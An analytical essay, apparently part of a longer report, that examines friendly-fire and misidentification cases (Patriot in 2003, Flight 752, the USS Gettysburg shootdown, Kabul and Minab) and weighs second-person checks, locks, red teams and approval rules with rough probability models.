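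None of these changes is a published rule that a second operator must independently identify a track before Patriot fires.

### Patriot compared with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy system on the cruiser Vincennes. Both can identify tracks and fire without human action, and both let operators choose how much to automate. Aegis crews have finer control because they can separately automate IFF queries, identity assignment and the removal of false tracks, such as those caused by weather.

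The larger difference is how the two services use the machines. The Army encouraged crews to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify an air track, which they can do manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and it warns them in training material that IFF equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured automated decisions and the Navy favoured human ones, but that neither approach prevented a disaster. Patriot crews accepted false classifications, while the Vincennes's crew reported a descent that their system's data contradicted.

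This comparison counts against the idea that adding people is enough, since the Vincennes had more people examining the track than a Patriot battery does. But it can't show which service's approach is safer, because it examines notorious failures without counting the errors each approach prevented. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote also dates from 1991, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes's crew had learned by 1988. The manual warns about faulty IFF, but it also instructs crews who are short of time to assume that a contact without a correct reply is an enemy.

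Later commentary has applied the Patriot cases to newer technology without adding evidence about 2003. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a flaw in an AI identification model could affect every unit that uses it, and contrasts this with the failure of a single battery in 2003. A single battery did shoot down the Tornado, but two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake in the F/A-18 shootdown. The article proposes letting red teams block a flawed system before it enters service, which might remove a shared cause of error that no second operator could detect in time.

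### Could slower approval let a real missile through?

The strongest reason for keeping Patriot automatic is that it stopped ballistic missiles in 2003. Crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Hawley criticizes automatic mode but accepts that people may be too slow to control each shot against a large missile attack. He also thought there was too little time to get Air Force approval for many ballistic missile engagements. In his words, the new restriction "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the war did not show what harm the delay would have done.

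An incoming missile that gets through can kill many more people than a mistaken shot at a jet. In February 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a timing error in Patriot's software had prevented an interception.

Suppose a second checker had reviewed all eleven engagements in 2003, wrongly approving 5% of shots at friendly aircraft and wrongly blocking 5% of shots at real missiles. If the checker's errors were independent of the first crew's, the expected number of airmen killed would have fallen from 3 to 0.15, but an average of 0.45 missiles would have gone unengaged. By this rough calculation, the check would have saved lives overall if each unengaged missile killed fewer than about six people. That threshold would fall to about three if half the causes of the false classifications also misled the checker, and further if the delay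 let any missiles through.

One compromise would be to require outside approval for shots at aircraft and anti-radiation missiles but let crews engage ballistic missiles at once. This might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the crews mistook that jet for a ballistic missile and could have fired without approval.

Checks made before a track appears avoid much of this tradeoff. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. CNA listed the lack of these corridors and the decision to put Patriot batteries in the Karbala area among the missed opportunities to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. Planners can set corridors, load IFF codes and test data links hours before a crew has to decide whether to fire.

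## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

An Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran, the launcher's operator needed approval from a coordination centre, failed to get a message through and fired without it.

Most of the evidence comes from Iran. Its civil aviation investigators published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021, but they treated the military's conduct as outside their investigation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) compares the investigators' account with videos, flight records and classified intelligence. The Canadian forensic team that made the comparison had no access to the launcher, its recordings or its crew.

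### From the alert to the second missile

On 3 January an American drone strike near Baghdad killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran retaliated five days later by firing about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied troops. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular military, expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile launchers into position around Tehran. Brigadier General Hajizadeh, who commanded its aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had warned units several times about incoming cruise missiles.

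One of the launchers was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles. The times in the table come mostly from Iran's reports.

| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 00:00 | The launcher arrives west of Tehran |
| About 02:00 | Iran attacks the bases in Iraq |
| About 04:00 | The military starts approving each airliner's departure |
| 04:54 | The crew moves the launcher 100 metres, by Iran's account |
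| 05:55 | Flight 752 gets clearance to start its engines |
| 06:07 | The launcher goes from standby to operation, by Iran's account |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile |
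| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes |

### An airliner that seemed to come from Iraq

A launcher's display shows directions correctly only if the crew has aligned the system with north. *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), by the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, reports that this crew misaligned the system after moving the launcher. The airliner was southeast of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest, but the display showed it on a bearing of 250 degrees, flying northeast. An ordinary departure therefore looked like an approach to Tehran from the direction of Iraq.

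The published figures are slightly inconsistent, with the aircraft's bearing off by 107 degrees and its course by 103. The error was 105 degrees, according to the final report.

Missile specialists told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden its climb. Agnes Callamard, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions (2020), wrote to Iran that the airliner's height, climb and speed reportedly didn't match those of a cruise missile using the terrain to hide. She asked whether the crew had considered these characteristics. The answer depends partly on how precisely the launcher displayed altitude, which the Canadian team could not establish.

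The launcher's crew may have had other ways to identify the aircraft. Its transponder was working, but Russian military IFF equipment often uses a different radio band from civil transponders, so the launcher may have been unable to interrogate it. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark.

Crews of older Russian systems sometimes mark civil air lanes on the radar screen with a pen, then watch real airliners to confirm the markings. Watching airliners would have been the useful step here, because a misaligned display would have shown them far outside lanes copied from a map. Without that step, the markings could have made Flight 752 look more suspicious.

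### When the centre didn't answer

The operator's report never reached the coordination centre and does not appear in its recordings. Under the procedure described by Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, an operator who can't reach the centre and receives no command to fire is "not authorized to fire". The operator fired 20 seconds after trying to make the report.

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's timeline shows 43 seconds between detection and the first launch, and another 30 before the second. The UN Special Rapporteur cited flight and missile-range data indicating that the crew took the first available shot, although the target's path allowed several later ones. If that is right, the operator could have kept trying to reach the centre without giving up the chance to fire.

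The operator launched the second missile after seeing the target continue on its path. Specialists told the Canadian team that the operator could probably still have stopped this missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance. Investigators could not determine how much damage the missile did.

Hajizadeh blamed the failed message on jamming or an overloaded network. The Government of Canada found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely. Either the link lacked capacity or the people at the centre couldn't keep up. Overload is particularly dangerous for an approval rule because a high alert increases the number of calls to the centre, making it hardest to reach when operators are more inclined to see an attack and a second opinion is most valuable.

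A successful call might have prevented the shootdown. The military had approved the airliner's departure about twenty minutes before the first launch, and Iran says a civil-military coordination office was receiving its radar and flight details. If the operator's centre had the same information, its evidence was independent of the misaligned launcher, so b in the earlier model would have been low. Its staff could have looked for the reported target southwest of Tehran and found nothing there.

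But Iran has not shown that the information reached the operator's centre, or explained how that centre was connected to the coordination office. If the centre had only the operator's description and the same warnings about cruise missiles, it might have approved the shot.

### Which parts of Iran's account does Canada dispute?

The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. Commanders had probably delegated the authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual because of the alert, but the team thought it very unlikely that they had delegated it to the operator.

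The main dispute is over how long the misalignment lasted. Iran says it began when the launcher moved 100 metres at 04:54, and that the launcher then stayed on standby until 06:07. The team doubted this because a vehicle driving such a short distance doesn't normally need realigning, and because leaving a launcher inactive made little sense during the highest alert.

Four airliners left the airport on similar paths between 05:00 and 05:39. If the misaligned launcher was operating, they too would have seemed to come from the southwest, and a crew following the rules would have asked the centre about them. The Government of Canada concluded that the centre very likely missed several chances to notice the error and tell the operator to stand down.

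Iran says the launcher went into operation only after those flights had left, which would make Flight 752 the first departure the launcher's crew could have tracked. That would explain why the crew did not fire on the earlier flights, which Canada's account does not explain. The Canadian team published no record of calls to the centre, so its conclusion about repeated calls also rests on what the crew should have done. The team did state, based partly on classified information, that Iran had tracked several targets without being able to distinguish airliners from threats.

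The team could not confirm that the operator had tried to call the centre. A network failure should have affected other launchers too, but Iran has not reported that it did.

Iran also has not explained what the rest of the crew did. A Tor-M1 generally needs three or four people, including a vehicle commander and a system operator. The commander might have agreed to the launch, objected to it or not known about it. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the system, which would make inexperience a less likely explanation.

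### The decision to keep the airspace open

Closing Tehran's airspace would have prevented the shootdown even without a second check, because there would have been no airliner to misidentify. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights leaving the airport as "low". It rated the risk as high on four air routes in western Iran and very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, reasoning that aircraft there would have too little time to divert if the Americans attacked. Iran also cited its experience of managing air traffic during its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

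The Canadian team considered this assessment severely flawed. Nobody could predict where a counterattack would come, and Iran had put launchers near the airport, evidently because it expected attacks in that area. Even on the western routes, airliners kept flying until about 05:15, three hours after the attack on the bases.

The team found no Iranian warning to airlines before Flight 752 left. The American aviation regulator had barred US airlines from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, but its notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline. The only Iranian precaution that applied to Flight 752 was that the military had to approve its departure. The military correctly identified the aircraft on the ground during this process, but the launcher's crew either never received that identification or failed to connect it with the target on the display.

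### Corrective measures and the search for evidence

In July 2020 Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported that the military had taken measures against each error in the chain, reducing the likelihood of a repeat to an "improbable level", but it did not describe them. The final report also referred to corrective action, which the Government of Canada called unspecified and unsubstantiated. It is unclear from these statements whether Iran added a backup radio link or a physical lock, or only issued a reminder of the existing rule. No published measure requires a second person to identify a target independently.

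Ukraine dismissed the final report as a cynical attempt to hide the true causes, according to AFP's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet absolves armed forces* (2021). An Iranian military prosecutor announced that ten officials had been indicted, but by June 2021 Iran had not published their names or the evidence against them.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft. The treaty concerns intentional acts, so it matters to the case whether the operator believed the target was a missile. The launcher's recordings could help settle that question and several of the disputes above. Canada also wants the International Civil Aviation Organization to close gaps that Iran's inquiry exposed in the rules for accident investigations, according to Transport Canada's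 *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*.

### A rule compared with a lock

If Iran's account is correct, the operator fired the launcher twice without any signal from the coordination centre, so the launcher did not need one to fire. This is an inference from the launches, since the design of the launch controls is not public. The launches don't prove that one person could fire alone, because another crew member may have helped.

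A rule that requires confirmation works only if the operator is willing to wait. A physical or electronic lock keeps the missile on the launcher until someone else releases it, just as separated keys in a nuclear missile silo prevent one officer from launching alone. The difference matters most when communications fail. An operator under a rule may decide that the emergency justifies an exception, or treat an unanswered call as permission to decide alone. A lock removes that choice, but it also stops the operator from firing at a real attacker.

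A simple example shows the tradeoff. Suppose an operator misidentifies 2% of friendly or civilian tracks as hostile, and the centre approves 10% of those mistakes when the call gets through. If the call fails, an operator bound only by a rule fires anyway half the time. Assume the operator recognises every real threat and the centre approves every correct request it receives.

| | Calls fail 20% of the time | Calls fail 50% of the time |
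|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots per 10,000 friendly or civilian tracks, rule only | 36 | 60 |
| Wrong shots per 10,000 friendly or civilian tracks, lock | 16 | 10 |
| Real threats not engaged, rule only | 10% | 25% |
| Real threats not engaged, lock | 20% | 50% |

As communications get worse, the rule prevents fewer wrong shots, while the lock prevents more because it blocks nearly every shot. No American counterattack came that morning, so a lock would not have weakened Iran's defence, but its commanders couldn't have known that no attack would come. Attackers often strike air defences first, and a launcher that depends on a distant centre becomes useless if they destroy the centre or the link to it.

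A backup link reduces this drawback without weakening the lock, as long as the same overload doesn't block both links. The Canadian team noted that Iran had not explained whether it had any other line of communication.

Another option is to require a second approval from the vehicle commander, who can respond even when every outside link has failed. That would stop an operator from firing alone, but the commander would see the same misaligned display and would probably have heard the same warnings about cruise missiles. To catch this error, the commander would have needed other evidence, such as a list of departures from the airport or a compass.

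## American jets shot down by friendly forces, 2024 and 2026

The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody died. Investigators concluded that sailors across the strike group (the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, its escorts and its aircraft) had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. In 2026 American forces lost three more jets to friendly fire over Kuwait and apparently a fourth near the Strait of Hormuz, but officials have published far less about those losses.

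Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg. Air Force Times describes the investigation in the most detail. The Navy released the report on 4 December 2025 with three others on the Truman's deployment. It was the most heavily redacted of the four, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

### How returning jets came to look like missiles

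The strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week, defending ships against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The crew of the Gettysburg, who made the mistake, were also in charge of the whole group's air defence.

On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first attack on Houthi targets. The cruiser's crew had not helped plan it. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that sailors in the combat information centre did not understand the timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had prepared its own air-defence briefing, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit involved.

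The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the carrier group spent several hours defending itself. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones were shot down, and that more drones were reported in the air. The crew's fear of cruise missiles was therefore reasonable. Commanders also switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

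Two systems, IFF and Link 16, should have marked the returning jets as friendly. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share tracks and friendly units report their position and identity. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16 failed that evening from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT, but it had apparently been working again for more than two hours when the Gettysburg fired, so that outage alone can't explain the mistake. The investigators also found a fault in how the ship handled friendly position reports.

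The IFF faults were intermittent. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found the display sometimes showed old replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted mode) or failed to match replies to tracks in the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is consistent with these findings only if "mechanical" excludes software and electronic faults.

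Several other things went wrong as the jets came back. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the launches. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that might have filled the gap, had a radar fault. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. Some radio messages to or from the returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the sailors on duty at the cruiser's consoles came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

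The two jets appeared on the team's screens as "unknown". Supposedly no friendly aircraft were still in the air, so the team took the jets for cruise missiles.

### How much did the missing replies prove?

The investigators blamed part of the error on "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Earlier watches had seen IFF fail, but nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the new watch did not know about the current fault (The Washington Times, 2025).

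A made-up example shows why a faulty IFF system mattered. Suppose that a working system misses 5% of friendly aircraft, a faulty one misses 50%, and a missile never replies. A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly jet not to reply if the system works, but only twice as likely if it is faulty. With a faulty system, the crew's confidence that a silent track is a missile should therefore depend more on what they already believe about the aircraft around them.

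| Belief before the IFF check | Chance of a missile if IFF works | Chance of a missile if IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jets are still returning, and 10% of unknown tracks are missiles | 69% | 18% |
| All jets have landed, and 90% of unknown tracks are missiles | 99% | 95% |

Knowing about the IFF fault makes a large difference to a crew that expects friendly jets, but hardly any to a crew that thinks they have all landed. A warning about the fault alone might not have stopped the new watch from firing. The crew also needed to know that jets were in the air, and the carrier was the obvious place to ask because the jets were on their way to land there.

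A second operator in the same room would probably have added little. Anyone who saw the "unknown" labels, trusted the IFF and thought the jets had already landed would have reached the same conclusion as the first operator. In terms of the earlier model, b was high inside the cruiser and probably much lower for people elsewhere in the strike group.

### The minute between the two missiles

At about 23:25 GMT, the cruiser fired the first missile at a Super Hornet carrying fuel for other jets. The pilot and weapons officer saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

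About a minute later, a second Super Hornet was approaching the carrier. Its crew had recently taken fuel from the first jet and had just seen the explosion. They watched another missile turn towards them and nearly ejected, but the pilot accelerated and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The cruiser's team also targeted a third friendly jet but didn't fire. This was the only mistaken engagement that ended before a launch, and the published accounts don't explain what stopped the team.

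Several people had reason to doubt that the targets were missiles.

| Person or group | Evidence that the targets were friendly | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg's watchstanders | "Multiple data points", mostly undisclosed | Failed to correct the captain's picture |
| Strike group's lawyer | Friendly "blue tracks" where others had reported a missile | Noticed them at about 23:25 |
| Jets' crews | Saw missiles turning towards them | Second crew made mayday calls |
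| Battle watch captain, on duty for the strike group | Reports of possible friendly fire | Gave no order to stop for almost five minutes |
| Strike group commander | Not published | Did not stop the second shot |

The lawyer's observation is the most revealing. If the tracks were blue on a screen that the strike group's staff could see, at least one display already showed the jets as friendly at about the time of the first launch. Identifying aircraft was not the lawyer's job, and the published accounts don't record whom the lawyer told, or how quickly.

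Someone also said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Business Insider reported that the second crew made mayday calls, and that a Navy helicopter crew saw the missile and had heard no warning before the launch. The calls from the jets were about as independent as evidence can be, because the aircrew knew whose side they were on without IFF. But they could object only once a missile was in the air. That was too late for the first jet, and it left about a minute for someone to hear the second crew's call, believe it, work out which ship was firing and reach its captain.

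Word of possible friendly fire then spread through the strike group, but the battle watch captain did not direct anyone to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order could have prevented the second launch only during the first minute. "Hold fire" might have helped for slightly longer, because in American air defence it also tells crews to stop missiles already in flight if they can, whereas "cease fire" lets them continue. The rest of the delay mattered because other jets could have been at risk.

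TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard". This doesn't contradict the finding about the battle watch captain, since other people may have made the calls. Ignoring a call and not hearing it are different failures. If the cruiser's crew heard a call and carried on, they misjudged it or thought the caller lacked the authority to stop them. If they never heard it, the problem was a crowded or separate radio circuit, and a more assertive caller might not have helped.

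### What was missing when "forceful backup" was missing

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the US Navy's term for subordinates openly challenging a decision they think is wrong.

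According to the investigators, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not give the backup that the Navy had trained and certified them to provide. So the Navy already expected everyone on watch to offer a second opinion.

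Forceful backup is a right to object, and it can fail in two ways that look the same from outside. A sailor may think the target is friendly but be too unsure or too junior to speak up, or may have contrary evidence on a screen without realising what it means. Breaking Defense reports that people up and down the chain of command failed "to spot red flags or voice concerns" and relied too much on the ship's technology, which suggests that both failures occurred.

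Encouraging sailors to speak up helps only if someone already suspects a mistake. When no one does, the crew needs better information or a procedure that makes someone check. If watchstanders had been required to answer "Which friendly aircraft are still airborne?" before each launch, even one who suspected nothing might have discovered the mistake.

Lack of practice probably made both problems worse. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut the whole group's planned exercise from ten days to two. A strike group official told the investigators there had been no chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. People who seldom work together may not know which reports to doubt or whom to call, and the investigators linked the lack of cohesion to "ineffective communication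 and informality". They also thought physical and psychological strain may have reduced the watchstanders' grasp of events.

### Captain, admiral or system?

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. They believed he could have understood and reduced the risks from faulty equipment and poorly prepared watchstanders.

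They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team was unable to help him regain an accurate picture. A fact on somebody else's console was "available to" Hodges only if that person recognised its importance and passed it on. The accounts don't give the time between the first sighting of each jet and the launch, so it is hard to judge how much he could have found out by asking.

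The finding about the strike group's admiral is easier to apply to a second check. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought he should have stepped in to stop the second shot. He had the authority to overrule the cruiser, and his staff had evidence that did not depend on the ship's consoles. But the launches were about a minute apart, which left him little time to receive the report, verify it and give an order.

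An automatic pause would need less judgement. A standing rule could require every ship to hold fire on unknown tracks as soon as anyone reports possible friendly fire, until someone outside the firing ship has identified them. During real attacks, though, the pause could let a missile through, and the first report might be mistaken. Commanders could soften the rule by exempting tracks that another ship's sensors had confirmed as missiles.

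Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander above the strike group, accepted some of the responsibility. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, given its equipment and proficiency. He thought a proper assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better backup.

A German warship, like the Gettysburg, misidentified a friendly aircraft during the campaign. In February 2024 it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the missiles missed only because the ship's radar system malfunctioned, according to Business Insider.

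### What the Navy changed

In January 2025 Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, announced three reviews, covering the incident, the strike group and wider safety lessons. Alongside him, officers presented early lessons about moving data faster between ships and shore and training aviators and ship crews together, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy's vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025).

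When the Navy released the investigation, officials described two main remedies:

- **Aegis corrections:** The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on deficiencies in Aegis, which the Vincennes also carried. The IFF problem turned out to affect ships "across the board", not only cruisers.
- **Training:** The Navy's surface warfare development centre led 15 initiatives in combat training. The officials' published remarks don't describe what each one requires.

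The first remedy, repairing the software fault, matters for any second check between ships. If another warship had the same fault, its crew might also have seen the jets as "unknown" and repeated the error while appearing to check it independently. The repair removes this shared source of error from many pairs of checkers at once. In December 2025 an official said the wider software repairs were still under way.

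The training may help crews notice faulty equipment and challenge a captain, but the number of initiatives doesn't measure whether it does. A better measure would be how often crews stop a mistaken launch in exercises where instructors secretly disable the IFF. The Navy has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from mishaps to future training, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

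Neither the Navy's summary nor any published account of the investigation describes a new rule requiring a second person to independently confirm a target before a ship fires, though the redacted passages could contain one. The remedies made public don't change the existing structure, in which the captain may fire and subordinates may object.

Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" but refused to publish them, so it is unclear what happened to the people involved. Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown, and The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour. Navy reports use "relieved" both for officers removed from command and for those whose successors arrive on schedule. Some accounts from the jets' crews reached social media, and investigators learned that the aviators were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another such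 incident.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

In March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, friendly fire destroyed three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses.

The identity of the shooter is less certain. Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while other press reports attribute all three to one Kuwaiti pilot flying an F/A-18. Both versions may be correct, because a country's air defences can include fighters, but no published investigation confirming the pilot's role has been found.

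The difference matters for second checks because a fighter pilot and a missile crew have different sensors and different people to consult. Until investigators report what the shooter saw, whether IFF worked and who approved the shots, the case is not evidence for or against a two-person rule.

CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* cites unnamed people who said one of the F-15E pilots ejected again about a month later, when a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran.

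### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the pilot of a US Air Force F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman and survived in good condition. Two days later US Central Command said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that a full investigation has begun and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

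Central Command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to merchant ships and American forces in the area. Officials have not identified the other aircraft, disclosed whether that aircraft fired a weapon or explained how the mistake happened. Before the American statement, Iranian officials claimed that another US aircraft had shot down the F-16. American officials also assess that another US aircraft was involved, but they have not confirmed a shootdown. They have not described an IFF check, a second crew member's role or a request for permission.

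The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". He defined the new one as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units" and argued that there is nothing friendly about such attacks. Frank finds it unclear whether the change makes the language more precise or merely presents the incidents differently.

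The new term, "incorrect targeting", is less precise in one respect, because it suggests that someone chose the wrong target, while a crew can also aim at a real enemy and hit a friend. It also poorly fits Hawley's explanation of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, that a missile launched at a false track hit a real jet. Investigators have not yet publicly established which kind of mistake occurred in the F-16 case.

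## Strikes on ground targets in Kabul, 2021, and Minab, 2026

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because it believed the driver was preparing a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military database still listed the school as part of a naval base. There was time for a second check in both cases, hours in Kabul and years in Minab, while the ship and missile crews in most of the earlier cases had only seconds or minutes to identify a target.

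### How the observers in Kabul came to agree

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport during the American evacuation. American forces then received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla. The strike cell, the team that watches a possible target and directs the drones, started following Ahmadi's car after linking one of its stops to the Islamic State's Afghan branch.

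From then on, ordinary errands looked like preparations. Ahmadi picked up colleagues, collected a laptop bag and loaded water containers to take home. The cell suspected the containers held explosives. Each observation seemed to add evidence, but none would have looked suspicious to someone who hadn't heard the warning. The car was also a weak match for the warning, because white Corollas are very common in Kabul.

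Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of law. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The surveillance video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time, though viewers who knew what to look for could see it.

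The cell had many observers, but they had the same warning and largely the same video, so b in the earlier model was close to one. CNN reported that the CIA, a separate organisation that was also watching, warned that civilians were probably present, but only seconds before the missile hit, which was too late to make a difference.

The mistaken belief also persisted after the strike. Officers took a second blast as proof that the car had carried explosives, though a gas tank in the courtyard was a more likely cause. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published an investigation that traced Ahmadi's day through interviews and security-camera footage. The journalists found the error mainly because they had different evidence, including testimony from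 people who knew what was in the containers.

### Why the inspector general wanted a red team

Said recommended adding a red team to the strike cell. Its members would ask what else could explain the observations, and what the cell would expect to see if the driver were harmless. In Kabul they might have asked who owned the buildings where the car stopped, since one was the aid organisation's office.

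A red team counters priming more than it counters the problem of shared information. If it watches the same video, it can't see what the camera misses, although it can ask for other evidence. It also needs the authority to delay a strike, or at least a commander who will listen. The role makes objecting easier, because a person ordered to disagree doesn't need the courage that a junior sailor needs for "forceful backup."

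The Pentagon adopted the idea in its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022. The plan treated misidentification as a separate problem, attributed part of it to cognitive biases, and called for red-teaming in the targeting process. It also provided for specialists to advise commanders on the people and buildings around a target, and for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support the work across the department.

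The centre opened in 2023. Its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to an unreleased Pentagon report cited by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from the combatant commands, the intelligence agencies and other bodies. Two defence officials said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm until the Pentagon pushed him out, said the centre had "little to no influence on or oversight or visibility on operations".

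The cuts may also have affected the no-strike list, a register of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. A former Pentagon worker told TribLIVE that the list was already known to be out of date and that work to update it stopped when the office responsible shrank. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that the command had only one person on the mission but gave no other details.

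The cuts alone do not explain Minab. The mistake in the target database was already years old by 2025 and had gone uncorrected while the centre was fully staffed. An up-to-date no-strike list might still have exposed it, because the same building would have appeared as a target on one list and as a school on the other.

### The school in Minab

The missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 on the first morning of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Estimates of the death toll differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Washington Post's March report, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave a toll of at least 175, and Bloomberg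 estimated that about 120 children were killed.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the same compound. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school also had its own entrance, a website and social media accounts.

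The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within two weeks, The New York Times reported that the military had preliminarily attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

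### The note from 2019

In June 2026 Bloomberg described how the Pentagon's information about the site had gone wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times version of that report. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the supposed naval facility had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Reviewers looked at the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database, and the analyst's note never reached the commanders.

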